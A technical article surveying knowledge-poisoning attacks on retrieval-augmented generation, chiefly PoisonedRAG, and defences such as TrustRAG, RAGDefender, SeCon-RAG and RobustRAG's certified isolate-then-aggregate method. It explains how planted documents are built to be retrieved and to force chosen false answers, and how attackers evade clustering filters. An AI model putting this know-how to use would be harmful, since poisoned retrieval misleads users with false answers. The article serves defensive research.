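# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against misleading documents with structured reasoning and evidence graphs

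## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how false documents change its answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. The system fetches documents relevant to the question and passes both to the model, which uses the documents to write its answer. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on information stored in its weights during training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. That knowledge ends at a cutoff date and is limited in specialised fields, and fetched documents can fill these gaps without retraining. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use RAG, as do assistants that companies use to answer questions about their own files.

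The answer depends on the text the system fetches, and outsiders can often write some of that text. Researchers have tried to limit the effect of false documents by filtering what the system fetches, by checking it against what the model learned in training, and by voting across documents. Newer proposals arrange the evidence as a graph of support and contradiction, or as a chain of scored facts, before the model answers.

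### From question to answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, use as their running example. The system holds a collection of texts, for instance Wikipedia cut into passages. Before anyone asks anything, a neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever then computes a score for every text $T_i$ in the collection:

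$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts (some retrievers use one network for both), and Sim measures how close the two embeddings are, for example by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the $k$ texts with the highest scores, called the retrieved set. Zou and colleagues mostly set $k$ to 5.

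The system next builds a prompt from the $k$ documents, the question and an instruction to answer from the documents. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's response as drawing on both its parametric knowledge and the retrieved text. The basic pipeline does not fix how much each counts. For the OpenAI question, the retrieved documents ordinarily include a passage saying that Sam Altman has held the post since 2019, and perhaps one about Tim Cook becoming CEO of Apple in 2011. The model then answers "Sam Altman".

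Some retrievers count matching words instead of using embeddings, giving rarer words more weight. The difference matters little here because both kinds compare each text only with the question.

### What a relevance score measures

The score depends only on the question and one passage, so it doesn't reflect whether the passage is true or how many other passages in the collection contradict it.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives a pharmacological example in which near-identical sentences give different concentrations (10, 20 or 50 nanomolar) at which the drug erlotinib inhibits the protein EGFR. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.97. On a benchmark of 40 such documents in ten groups of four, retrieval by embedding ranked the right document first 20% of the time, while picking at random within a group would give 25%.

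Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested which features of a document raise its retrieval score. They started with facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). For each triple, they wrote a question about the object and made pairs of documents that differed in one controlled way. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the key sentence at the start, matched a name exactly or repeated it. Most retrievers also scored a document higher when it contained the answer, but this effect was often weaker than the others.

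The researchers then combined these features in pairs of documents. One document repeated the subject's name but never gave the answer, while the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Over 250 pairs, the best of eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in 8.0% of cases, and the worst in 0.4%. When the researchers added a plausible wrong answer to the first document, retrievers ranked that document above the true one every time. The pairs are deliberately lopsided, since few real encyclopedia passages surround their one relevant sentence with unrelated text. The test is therefore good evidence of what raises a document's score, but not of how often an attacker would succeed in practice.

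Scores can still depend partly on truth, because an embedding model is usually a language model with further training and retains some of what the language model absorbed. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared sentences that shared a subject and a relation and differed only in the object. In all eight retrievers tested, the sentence naming the standard answer tended to have a larger scoring advantage when the underlying model assigned that answer a higher probability (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). A weaker correlation, 0.13 to 0.30, remained even when the sentence with the familiar name expressed the wrong relation. The scores therefore favour the familiar answer, which is out of date when the correct answer has changed.

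*Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) also finds that correct completions had higher average similarity to the question than incorrect ones, and attributes this to surface similarity. The twelve embedding models it tested still mostly scored 25–35% on a factuality benchmark where the language models they came from reached 60–70%. The tendency to favor correct completions is of little use to a defender, because an attacker can write false text with the surface features that raise its similarity score.

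### Error, disagreement and poisoning

Retrieved documents can disagree even without an attack. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of such cases. Sources may give different answers that are all correct because the question was underspecified. They may present opposing views on a contested matter, in which case a good answer can report both sides. On a factual question, some sources may be out of date, or some may be wrong, and in both cases the system has to select the correct answer.

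Misinformation is the rarest category in the dataset that goes with this taxonomy. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reports that five of the dataset's 458 questions involve misinformation and 62 involve outdated information. The dataset is too small to show much about how common each case is in real traffic. But the scarcity of misinformation examples does explain why researchers testing defences against false documents generally have to write those documents themselves.

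In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model create misleading documents by making small edits to genuine passages. Some edits changed a single fact, such as a year, some reversed a claim, some kept the facts but shifted the framing, and some invented details, such as a committee that never existed. The researchers scored long answers by splitting them into claims and checking each claim against evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.88% without retrieval, but 53.88% when half of the retrieved passages were corrupted and 39.87% when all of them were.

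Misinformation here means any false or misleading content in the retrieved set, regardless of who put it there or why. Knowledge poisoning is the narrower case in which someone plants documents in the collection to produce a chosen wrong answer. Planted documents can look the same as other misinformation. In the OpenAI example, Zou and colleagues plant a short news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. Beside a genuine passage saying that Altman has been CEO since 2019, the planted item reads like an update to an outdated source, and a system that trusted the most recent date would choose the planted item.

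Attackers differ from careless authors mainly by coordinating their false claims. People who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones, and *MIRAGE* relies on this pattern by assuming that correct claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. That assumption is reasonable for honest errors. In coordinated poisoning, however, an attacker can write five documents that all make the same false claim, so agreement among them no longer indicates that anyone checked it.

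### What the attacker can do

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, sort attacks on RAG by whether they corrupt the document collection, tamper with the retriever (by hiding a trigger in it, for example) or alter the prompt. Everything below assumes the first kind, in which the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot change the retriever, the language model or the existing documents. Prompt injection also works through planted documents, but it is a different attack because the planted text contains instructions to the model instead of false facts.

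Adding documents to a collection is easy. Collections built from the web include pages that anyone can publish, an employee can write to a company's internal store, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Threat models differ in what the attacker knows as well as in what the attacker can alter. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the collection nor query the language model. The attacker also knows nothing about the retriever's internals in their black-box setting, but has its parameters in their white-box setting, as anyone would if the system used a public retriever. They justify the white-box setting by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. The same principle is a reason to assume that the attacker has read about the defence.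 Few published tests include adaptive poisoning, which is designed with that knowledge.

A planted document may never be retrieved, so the important count is $k'$, the number of planted documents among the $k$ retrieved. If an attacker plants five documents and three of them are among the ten retrieved, then $k = 10$ and $k' = 3$.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG*, a preprint of February 2024 that Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, set the problem in the form that later work has used. The attacker picks a set of target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each. Success is the share of those questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer, the attack success rate:

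$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\text{the system answers } Q_i \text{ with } R_i\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A low attack success rate does not mean the answers are correct, since a model that outputs "I don't know" for every question has a rate of zero.

Zou and colleagues use this objective to derive two conditions that a planted document must meet. The retrieval condition is that the document scores high enough to enter the retrieved set. The generation condition is that the model, given this document alone, produces the target answer. A text optimised only for closeness to the question can meet the first condition but fail the second, because it may not assert anything. Zou and colleagues therefore compose the document from two parts. One resembles the question, so that the retriever scores the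 document highly, and the other supports the target answer, because the model tends to repeat what its documents state.

Attacks that met only one condition mostly failed. Some used documents that the retriever almost always returned but that asserted no answer, and these succeeded on 1–6% of questions. Others used documents optimised to force an output from the model, with no regard to retrieval. The retriever never returned these documents, and the attacks succeeded on 1–2% of questions.

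The false statement without the part that raises its retrieval score was an exception. The retriever often returned it anyway because it was already on topic. The table compares this statement with the full black-box attack, with five planted documents per question, $k = 5$ and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. The questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are answered from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages.

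| Question set | Texts in the collection | Full attack: planted share of retrieved set | Full attack: success rate | False statement only: planted share | False statement only: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 48% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 36% | 57% |

The headline 97% attack success rate on Natural Questions comes from 100 questions and is now dated, since Zou and colleagues tested language models from 2023 (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna). The measure can also overstate the attack's success, because it counts any response that contains the target answer, even in a sentence that rejects it. When the researchers read the responses themselves, GPT-4's figure on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by a point.

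The share of retrieved documents that are planted matters more for judging defences. In the full attack, $k'$ was close to $k$, so the model received almost nothing but false documents and an instruction to answer from them. Unsurprisingly, it did so, and a defence that only compares retrieved documents with each other would have had almost no genuine ones to compare.

On MS-MARCO, the false statement alone made up 36% of the retrieved set on average and still produced the wrong answer on 57% of questions. Planted documents may have filled the whole set for some of those questions, which an average would not show. Zou and colleagues also raised $k$ to 50 while planting only five documents, which caps the planted share at 10%. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions in the black-box setting and 43% in the white-box setting. Attacks therefore work better when planted documents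 are the majority, but they can succeed when they are not. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) plants only one text per question.

The white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of questions in the three question sets, no better than the black-box attack. Grading the retrieved documents for relevance helped little, because the planted documents were relevant and passed. Zou and colleagues tested the attack against Self-RAG, whose language model learns to use retrieved text selectively and critique its own output, and CRAG, which adds a separate evaluator of retrieval quality. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack still succeeded on 77% of questions against Self-RAG and 78% against CRAG.

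The attack is also hard to detect by monitoring only the system's average accuracy. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved planted documents for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and no answers to those questions changed.

### What a defence has to work with

Defences that consider more than relevance need a way to compare what documents assert. Many use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two statements and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. It should classify "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" and "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" as a contradiction, and the first statement and "OpenAI has its offices in San Francisco" as neutral. Like the relevance score, this classification compares two texts without checking either against facts about the world. A contradiction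 therefore means that the statements cannot both be true, but does not show which to discard.

Comparing documents is harder when no single one contains the answer. "In which city was the CEO of OpenAI born?" is a multi-hop question because the system needs one document to identify the CEO and another to find that person's birthplace. An attacker only needs to corrupt the first step. If the system accepts a false claim that Tim Cook is the CEO, accurate biographies of Cook will supply his birthplace, and the final answer will be wrong even though most of the documents supporting it are genuine.

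Under this threat model, the attacker writes the planted documents and so controls how closely they match the question, what dates and details they give, and how well they agree with one another. The attacker can also raise $k'$ by planting more documents, sometimes until it nearly equals $k$. The attacker cannot change the genuine documents or the model's weights, but the genuine documents are not labelled as genuine, and the weights may contain nothing about the question, which is why the system retrieves documents. The difficulty for a defence is finding a signal that the attacker does not also control.

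## Filtering suspicious documents and checking them against what the model already knows

The simplest defences remove documents from the retrieved set before the language model answers. They need some property that separates planted documents from genuine ones. The earliest filters used traces that particular attacks happened to leave in the text.

### Unnatural and repeated text

Some attacks build a planted document by swapping one fragment of a word at a time and keeping the changes that raise its retrieval score. The result often reads as gibberish, which a defender can detect by computing the text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

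$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Scrambled text has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so the filter discards every document whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

PoisonedRAG's black-box attack leaves no such trace, because a language model writes the false statement and the rest of the document is the question itself. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the perplexity of clean and planted texts and found considerable overlap, contrary to an earlier claim that the two differ markedly. A threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts would therefore discard many genuine ones. Attackers can also optimise against the filter. Adversarial Decoding, one of the attacks tested in *TrustRAG*, scores candidate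 texts for readability as it composes them.

Duplicate filters delete repeated copies of a text, for instance by computing a fingerprint of each document and keeping one document per fingerprint. This stops an attacker who pastes the same false paragraph five times, but changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. PoisonedRAG easily varies the wording by having a language model write several versions at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

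### Planted documents that resemble one another

An attacker can avoid repeated wording more easily than similar meaning. Planted documents for one question must all match it and support the same wrong answer, so their embeddings tend to lie close together. On MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted documents and 0.309 between genuine ones. Their defence, RAGDefender, uses this difference, and so does TrustRAG.

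TrustRAG's first stage takes the embeddings of the retrieved documents and applies K-means clustering, which here divides them into two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{d \in C_j} \lVert f_T(d) - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average embedding in cluster $j$. A tight cluster is suspicious, and the threshold for cosine similarity is 0.85. If the attacker planted only one document, however, the tighter cluster may be mostly genuine. TrustRAG therefore also computes ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and keeps a cluster whose documents overlap too little (the threshold is 0.25).

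Zhou and colleagues report how well this stage detects planted texts as an F1 score, which combines the share of planted texts caught with the share of removals that were correct (a perfect filter scores 100). On Natural Questions, with the embedding model SimCSE, F1 was 97.5 with five planted texts per question, 84.9 with two and 3.1 with one. The stage also removes genuine documents, presumably because those on the same subject can form a tight cluster too. On unpoisoned collections, it kept 85.0% of retrieved documents for Natural Questions, 81.8% for HotpotQA and 70.6% for MS-MARCO.

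RAGDefender first estimates how many documents are planted and then decides which ones to remove. For questions that a single document can answer, it splits the retrieved set by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each document as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two until two clusters remain. It then picks the five top-scoring terms in the set by TF-IDF, a weight that rises with a word's frequency in a document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. Let $N_{\text{TF-IDF}}$ be the number of documents containing more than half of those terms, and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller cluster. The estimate is

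$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{TF-IDF}} \le k/2 \\ k - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In other words, if the key terms recur in most of the retrieved documents, RAGDefender assumes that the larger cluster is the planted one.

Multi-hop questions need another estimate, because their genuine documents cover different subjects and may not form a cluster. RAGDefender computes each document's mean similarity to the others, $s_i^{\text{mean}}$, and its median similarity, $s_i^{\text{median}}$. It counts a document as planted if both values are high for the set:

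$$N_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\big(s_i^{\text{mean}} > \bar{s}\big)\cdot \mathbb{I}\big(s_i^{\text{median}} > \tilde{s}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of all the means and $\tilde{s}$ the median of all the medians.

To choose which documents to remove, RAGDefender lists the most similar pairs in the retrieved set, taking as many pairs as $N_{\text{adv}}$ documents can form among themselves (and at least one). Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of documents $i$ and $j$, and $P$ for the listed pairs, it scores each document by

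$$f_i = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \mathrm{sgn}(s_{ij})\, s_{ij}^2$$

and removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ documents with the highest scores. Suppose six of ten retrieved documents are planted and the estimate is correct. Six documents form 15 pairs. If the planted documents are the most alike, those 15 pairs fill the list, so each planted document appears in five of them and no genuine document appears at all.

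On Natural Questions, with four planted documents for every genuine one, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. It estimated an average of 21.4 planted documents per question, when there were actually 20. At a ratio of six to one, averaged over six language models, attacks succeeded on 34% of questions with only the first stage, 52% with only the second and 5% with both. The filter makes no extra calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per question.

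However, the Natural Questions and MS-MARCO tests suit the method. In both, one genuine document contained the answer and the others were only tangentially related, so the genuine documents had little reason to resemble each other. When a question is well covered, several genuine documents will give the same answer in similar terms, and the formulas cannot distinguish their agreement from that of an attacker's documents. The single-document estimate is also never zero, because the smaller of two clusters contains at least one document. RAGDefender therefore removes something even from a clean set. This did little harm in Kim and colleagues' test without an attack, where accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 2% with Gemini and did not measurably change with the other models.

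Results were weaker elsewhere. When Kim and colleagues added RAGDefender to BlendedRAG, an existing RAG framework, the attack success rate on MS-MARCO fell only from 87% to 78%. A single planted document, which has no other planted document to resemble, succeeded on 20% of HotpotQA questions with the language model Vicuna-7B. When there were a hundred planted documents for each genuine one, the attack success rate reached 82% with LLaMA-7B. Kim and colleagues also report that performance can be inconsistent when $k$ exceeds 10.

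They tested several forms of adaptive evasion on MS-MARCO, with two planted documents for each genuine one. An attacker who minimised the cosine similarity among the planted texts succeeded on 15% of questions, compared with 97% with no defence. Replacing words with synonyms to defeat TF-IDF succeeded on 12%, paraphrasing with different sentence structures on 8%, and a mixture of these tactics on 13%. In a separate test on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of documents, each supporting a different wrong answer, and outnumbered the genuine documents ten to one. This attack succeeded on 18% of questions, compared with 99% without the defence.

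Kim and colleagues suggest that synonyms fail because a planted text must keep key terms to stay close to the question. This is plausible, and it would limit any attacker who needs many documents. But the success rates alone do not show whether RAGDefender recognised dissimilar texts or whether the attacker failed to make the texts dissimilar. Kim and colleagues do not prove that planted documents always cluster, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

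### Comparing documents with parametric knowledge

TrustRAG's second stage uses the model's parametric knowledge, which the attacker cannot alter, to check whatever the clustering leaves behind. It has three steps:

1. The language model writes a passage of under 50 words from memory, or states that it doesn't know.
2. The model receives this passage together with the remaining documents and consolidates them. The prompt tells it to exclude documents that dictate an answer without context, resemble instructions, are irrelevant or conflict with the rest, and to prioritise the most consistent ones.
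3. The model receives the consolidated text and its own passage, with a warning that the external information may be unreliable, and gives a final answer.

The whole procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG. The table shows results on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, $k = 5$ and PoisonedRAG's texts without the question prepended.

| Planted texts per question | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, clustering only | Attack success, both stages | Accuracy, both stages |
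|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |

Clustering provides most of the protection against several planted texts, and the model's own assessment provides most of it against one. The result in the top row also depends heavily on what the model already knew. If the retriever returns all five planted texts, no genuine document is left to supply the answer, but Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of these questions correctly without any documents.

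Zhou and colleagues also varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted texts to make them harder to cluster. With the language model Mistral Nemo 12B on Natural Questions, the attack still succeeded on only 1–9% of questions. These figures combine both stages, so they don't establish that the clustering still worked.

TrustRAG performed much less well in an outside test. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used Confundo, an attack that optimises planted texts to survive preprocessing, reranking and paraphrasing. With one planted document per question and DeepSeek-Chat as the language model, the attack succeeded on 26.0% of questions against TrustRAG and 27.5% against undefended RAG, averaged over five datasets. A single planted document forms no cluster for the clustering stage to detect, so the result mainly concerns the second stage. *Cordon-MAS* also proposes a rival defence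 and describes its TrustRAG baseline only as "consensus scoring", so it is unclear how closely that baseline follows the original.

TrustRAG's second stage builds on AstuteRAG, a method that Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, designed for unreliable retrieval in general, with planted documents as one case. It takes a question $q$ and retrieved documents $E$, and needs only the ability to prompt the language model $\mathcal{M}$. The model first writes up to $\hat{m}$ passages from memory, which the method adds to the retrieved ones:

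$$I = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}}, q, \hat{m}), \qquad D_0 = E \oplus I$$

Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the prompt for writing passages and $\oplus$ joins the two lists. Every passage carries a label, $S_0$, saying whether it came from memory or retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict and drops irrelevant material. It can repeat this consolidation, each time working from the original passages and the latest grouping:

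$$\langle D_{j+1}, S_{j+1} \rangle = \mathcal{M}\big(p_{\text{con}}, q, \langle D_0, S_0\rangle, \langle D_j, S_j\rangle\big)$$

Finally, the model proposes one answer per group and selects the most reliable. Its criteria include the source of the passages, agreement across sources, frequency and thoroughness. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), which describes the same method, also lists the model's stated confidence. In the main experiments, the model wrote at most one passage and did the grouping and answering in a single call.

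Wang and colleagues tested AstuteRAG on questions from four datasets, with ten Google Search results per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly without retrieval, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with AstuteRAG. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 51.3%, 53.7% and 59.2% correctly. These tests covered the ordinary errors of web search, while the TrustRAG tests used planted documents. In the TrustRAG tests on Natural Questions, attacks against AstuteRAG with GPT-4o succeeded 6% of the time with one planted text and 24% with five.

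An example from Wang and colleagues helps explain that rise. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model answered Zachary Levi from memory. Four retrieved documents named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee, with 95% confidence, because multiple sources confirmed it. If an attacker had written the four documents, the same reasoning would have produced the attacker's answer. TrustRAG's instruction to prioritise the most consistent documents has the same weakness whenever the clustering fails to remove coordinated planted texts.

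### When parametric knowledge is wrong, missing or out of date

The accuracy of the model's knowledge limits how well this check works. In Wang and colleagues' data, the model's answers from memory and from retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of questions, with one of the two correct. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and retrieval in 52.6%, so a rule that always trusted one source would have been wrong about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80% of conflicts, so weighing the passages helps. However, these conflicts arose naturally, and nobody had written the documents to look reliable.

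The gain can disappear when the model has little relevant knowledge. PopQA consists of questions about obscure subjects, and Mistral Nemo 12B answered 23.0% of them correctly from memory. Retrieval raised this to 32.6%, and AstuteRAG scored the same. Wang and colleagues caution that the method depends on strong reasoning and instruction-following, which may limit its use with weaker models. For a company's internal documents, a model may have no relevant knowledge. If it then responds that it doesn't know, as TrustRAG's prompt instructs, the defence can only compare the documents with each other.

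Facts that changed after training are a harder case because the model may be confident about the old answer. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive after the model's cutoff date. A true report of the appointment contradicts the model's memory just as PoisonedRAG's false story about Tim Cook does. A system that favours memory rejects both, while one that favours recent documents accepts both. A strict check against parametric knowledge therefore rejects some of the current information that retrieval is meant to supply. The TrustRAG tests could not reveal this problem because their question sets date from 2018 and 2019, well before the models they used.

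### Reducing a document's influence without removing it

All the filters so far make a yes-or-no decision about each document, and a wrong decision loses genuine evidence. CrAM, short for credibility-aware attention modification, keeps every document but reduces the influence of those with low credibility scores. It works inside the language model. As the model processes each token, its attention weights determine how much the other tokens contribute, and many parallel units called attention heads each compute their own weights. CrAM identifies the heads with the most influence on wrong answers drawn from misinformation. In those heads, it multiplies the weight $a_j$ on token $j$ by the credibility $c_j$ of the document containing that token, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

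$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{a_j\, c_j}{\sum_l a_l\, c_l}$$

If two documents receive equal attention but have credibility scores of 1 and 0.1, the first has ten times the weight of the second after adjustment. The model can still use the doubtful document if nothing else answers the question.

CrAM takes credibility scores as input, so it does not itself detect planted documents. If another language model assigns the scores by reading the text, it faces the same difficulty as the filters, and a planted document that gets a high score keeps its influence. CrAM also requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with models available only through a commercial interface.

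### Filtering on entities, intent and relations

Texts with close embeddings can make different claims, so *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a description of what each document asserts. A language model reads document $d$ and extracts its entities $E_d$ (such as people and companies), its intent $I_d$ (the purpose of the passage) and the relations $R_d$ between the entities. The entities and relations form a small graph of the document. From the planted OpenAI story, for example, the model could extract the entities Tim Cook, Apple and OpenAI, with relations stating that Cook left Apple and runs OpenAI.

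SeCon-RAG then applies two filters. One uses K-means to flag documents that lie very close to the centre of a cluster. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the text makes this intention clear.) The other asks a language model to compare the document's graph with those of ten genuine documents that the researchers picked by hand from each dataset, and score their similarity from 0 to 1. It flags documents with low scores, on the grounds that planted texts tend to have sparse graphs with isolated claims, while genuine ones are densely connected.

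The system removes a document only if both filters flag it:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{removed}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{cluster}} \cap \mathcal{D}_{\text{semantic}}$$

This protects genuine documents that happen to cluster, but it also means an attacker needs to escape only one of the two filters. A single planted text may avoid the clustering filter without effort, and an attacker could try to defeat the graph comparison by writing a false story with plenty of connected detail.

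Documents that pass go through a conflict check just before the language model answers. The model uses the extracted entities, intent and relations to judge whether each document fits the question, agrees with the other retrieved documents and is consistent with its own knowledge. It labels each document poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers from the trustworthy ones.

With GPT-4o on HotpotQA and five planted texts per question, Si and colleagues report 83.6% accuracy and a 2.4% attack success rate for SeCon-RAG, compared with 80.9% and 2.7% for TrustRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, however, attacks succeeded on 10.9% of questions against SeCon-RAG and 3.0% against TrustRAG. With the smallest model, Qwen-7B, attacks using a single planted text succeeded against SeCon-RAG on 17.5% to 21.8% of questions across the three datasets.

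Most of the protection seems to come from the conflict check. In a test with Mistral 12B on heavily poisoned HotpotQA questions, the attack success rate was 8% for the full SeCon-RAG system, 25% without the two initial filters and 56% without the conflict check. The check relies partly on parametric knowledge and on agreement among documents, so it has the weaknesses of both. The extraction gives the model an explicit list of claims to compare, but each graph covers only one document. SeCon-RAG does not record which documents support or contradict one another, so the language model has to work that out within a prompt.

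## Answering from each document separately and combining the answers

After filtering, the model still reads the remaining documents in one prompt, where a single planted document can affect how it interprets all the others. Isolation prevents this by having the model answer the question once for each document, seeing only that document, before the system combines the answers. If $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved documents are planted, the attacker can corrupt at most $k'$ of the $k$ answers, however persuasive the planted text is. The remaining difficulty is combining the answers so that a few bad ones don't have a disproportionate influence on the result.

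### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach, which they call isolate-then-aggregate, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, with a system named RobustRAG. They assume a strong attacker who knows the defence, its settings, the model's weights, the collection and the question. The attacker can insert $k'$ documents, with any content and at any rank, into the retrieved set of $k$ documents. These displace the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine documents, leaving the other $k - k'$ unchanged.

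Combining answers is easy for multiple-choice questions, because the system can count votes. With free text, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a simple count would treat them as different. RobustRAG has two ways around this. The first is keyword aggregation:

1. The model answers from each document alone, or responds "I don't know" if the document contains nothing relevant. Let $n$ be the number of responses that give an answer.
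2. The system extracts keywords from each answer (mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, and phrases made of neighbouring ones). It counts a keyword only once per response, so repetition within a document gains the attacker nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches the threshold $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$.
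4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without the documents, and writes the final answer.

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and each yields an answer. Then $n = 10$ and $\mu = \min(2, 3) = 2$. If one document is planted, nine answers name Sam Altman and one names Tim Cook. Cook's count of 1 is below $\mu$, so the system drops his name, and the model writes its final answer from a list containing only Altman. The table shows what happens as $k'$ rises, with a simple majority vote for comparison.

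| Planted documents, $k'$ | Answers naming Altman | Answers naming Cook | Majority vote | Names that pass the keyword threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Altman | Altman |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Altman | Altman, Cook |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Altman | Altman, Cook |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie | Altman, Cook |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Cook | Altman, Cook |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | Cook | Cook |

The majority vote flips at six planted documents. The keyword method becomes unreliable at two, because the final prompt then contains both names without showing that eight documents named Altman and two named Cook. The model's choice may therefore depend on parametric knowledge or chance.

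One planted document can be enough when few genuine documents contain the answer. If three answers name Altman, one names Cook and six responses are "I don't know", then $n = 4$ and $\mu = 0.8$, so Cook's single mention passes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this happens whenever five or fewer documents yield an answer. A higher threshold would block more planted keywords, but it would also remove more genuine ones. (An appendix lists the same certified scores beside $\alpha = 0.3$, so it is unclear which setting produced them. With 0.3, the ten-document example would withstand two planted documents and let the third through.)

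The second method, decoding aggregation, combines the model's predictions while it is writing. At each step, the model computes a vector $v_j$ of probabilities for the next token from each document $j$ separately, given the answer so far. The system adds the vectors:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_j v_j$$

It then compares the two tokens with the highest totals, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $p_1 - p_2 > \eta$, it outputs the leading token. Otherwise it outputs the token the model would generate without any documents. A probability cannot exceed 1, so $k'$ planted documents can add at most $k'$ to a token's total. This method retains more of a long answer than a list of keywords does, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run it with GPT-3.5 because that would have required too many calls to the commercial interface.

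### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks gives an optimistic estimate if a better attack exists. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound that holds for every attack within their threat model. Let $M(r', a)$ be the quality of a response $r'$ given the correct answer $a$, which for short questions is 1 if the response contains $a$ and 0 otherwise. A defence has $\tau$-robustness on a question if

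$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every response } r' \text{ that } k' \text{ planted documents could cause}$$

When $\tau = 1$, the system answers correctly no matter what the attacker writes. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the researchers can prove this.

An attacker could plant any of infinitely many texts, but these can change the combined result in only a limited number of ways. For a majority vote, if $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved documents are planted, the calculation counts the answers from the remaining $k - k'$ genuine documents. The attacker cannot overturn the leading answer if it is ahead by more than $k'$ votes among them. For example, if ten documents all contain the right answer and an attacker replaces four, the six genuine votes still outnumber the four planted ones. Replacing five could produce a tie, so the certificate fails.

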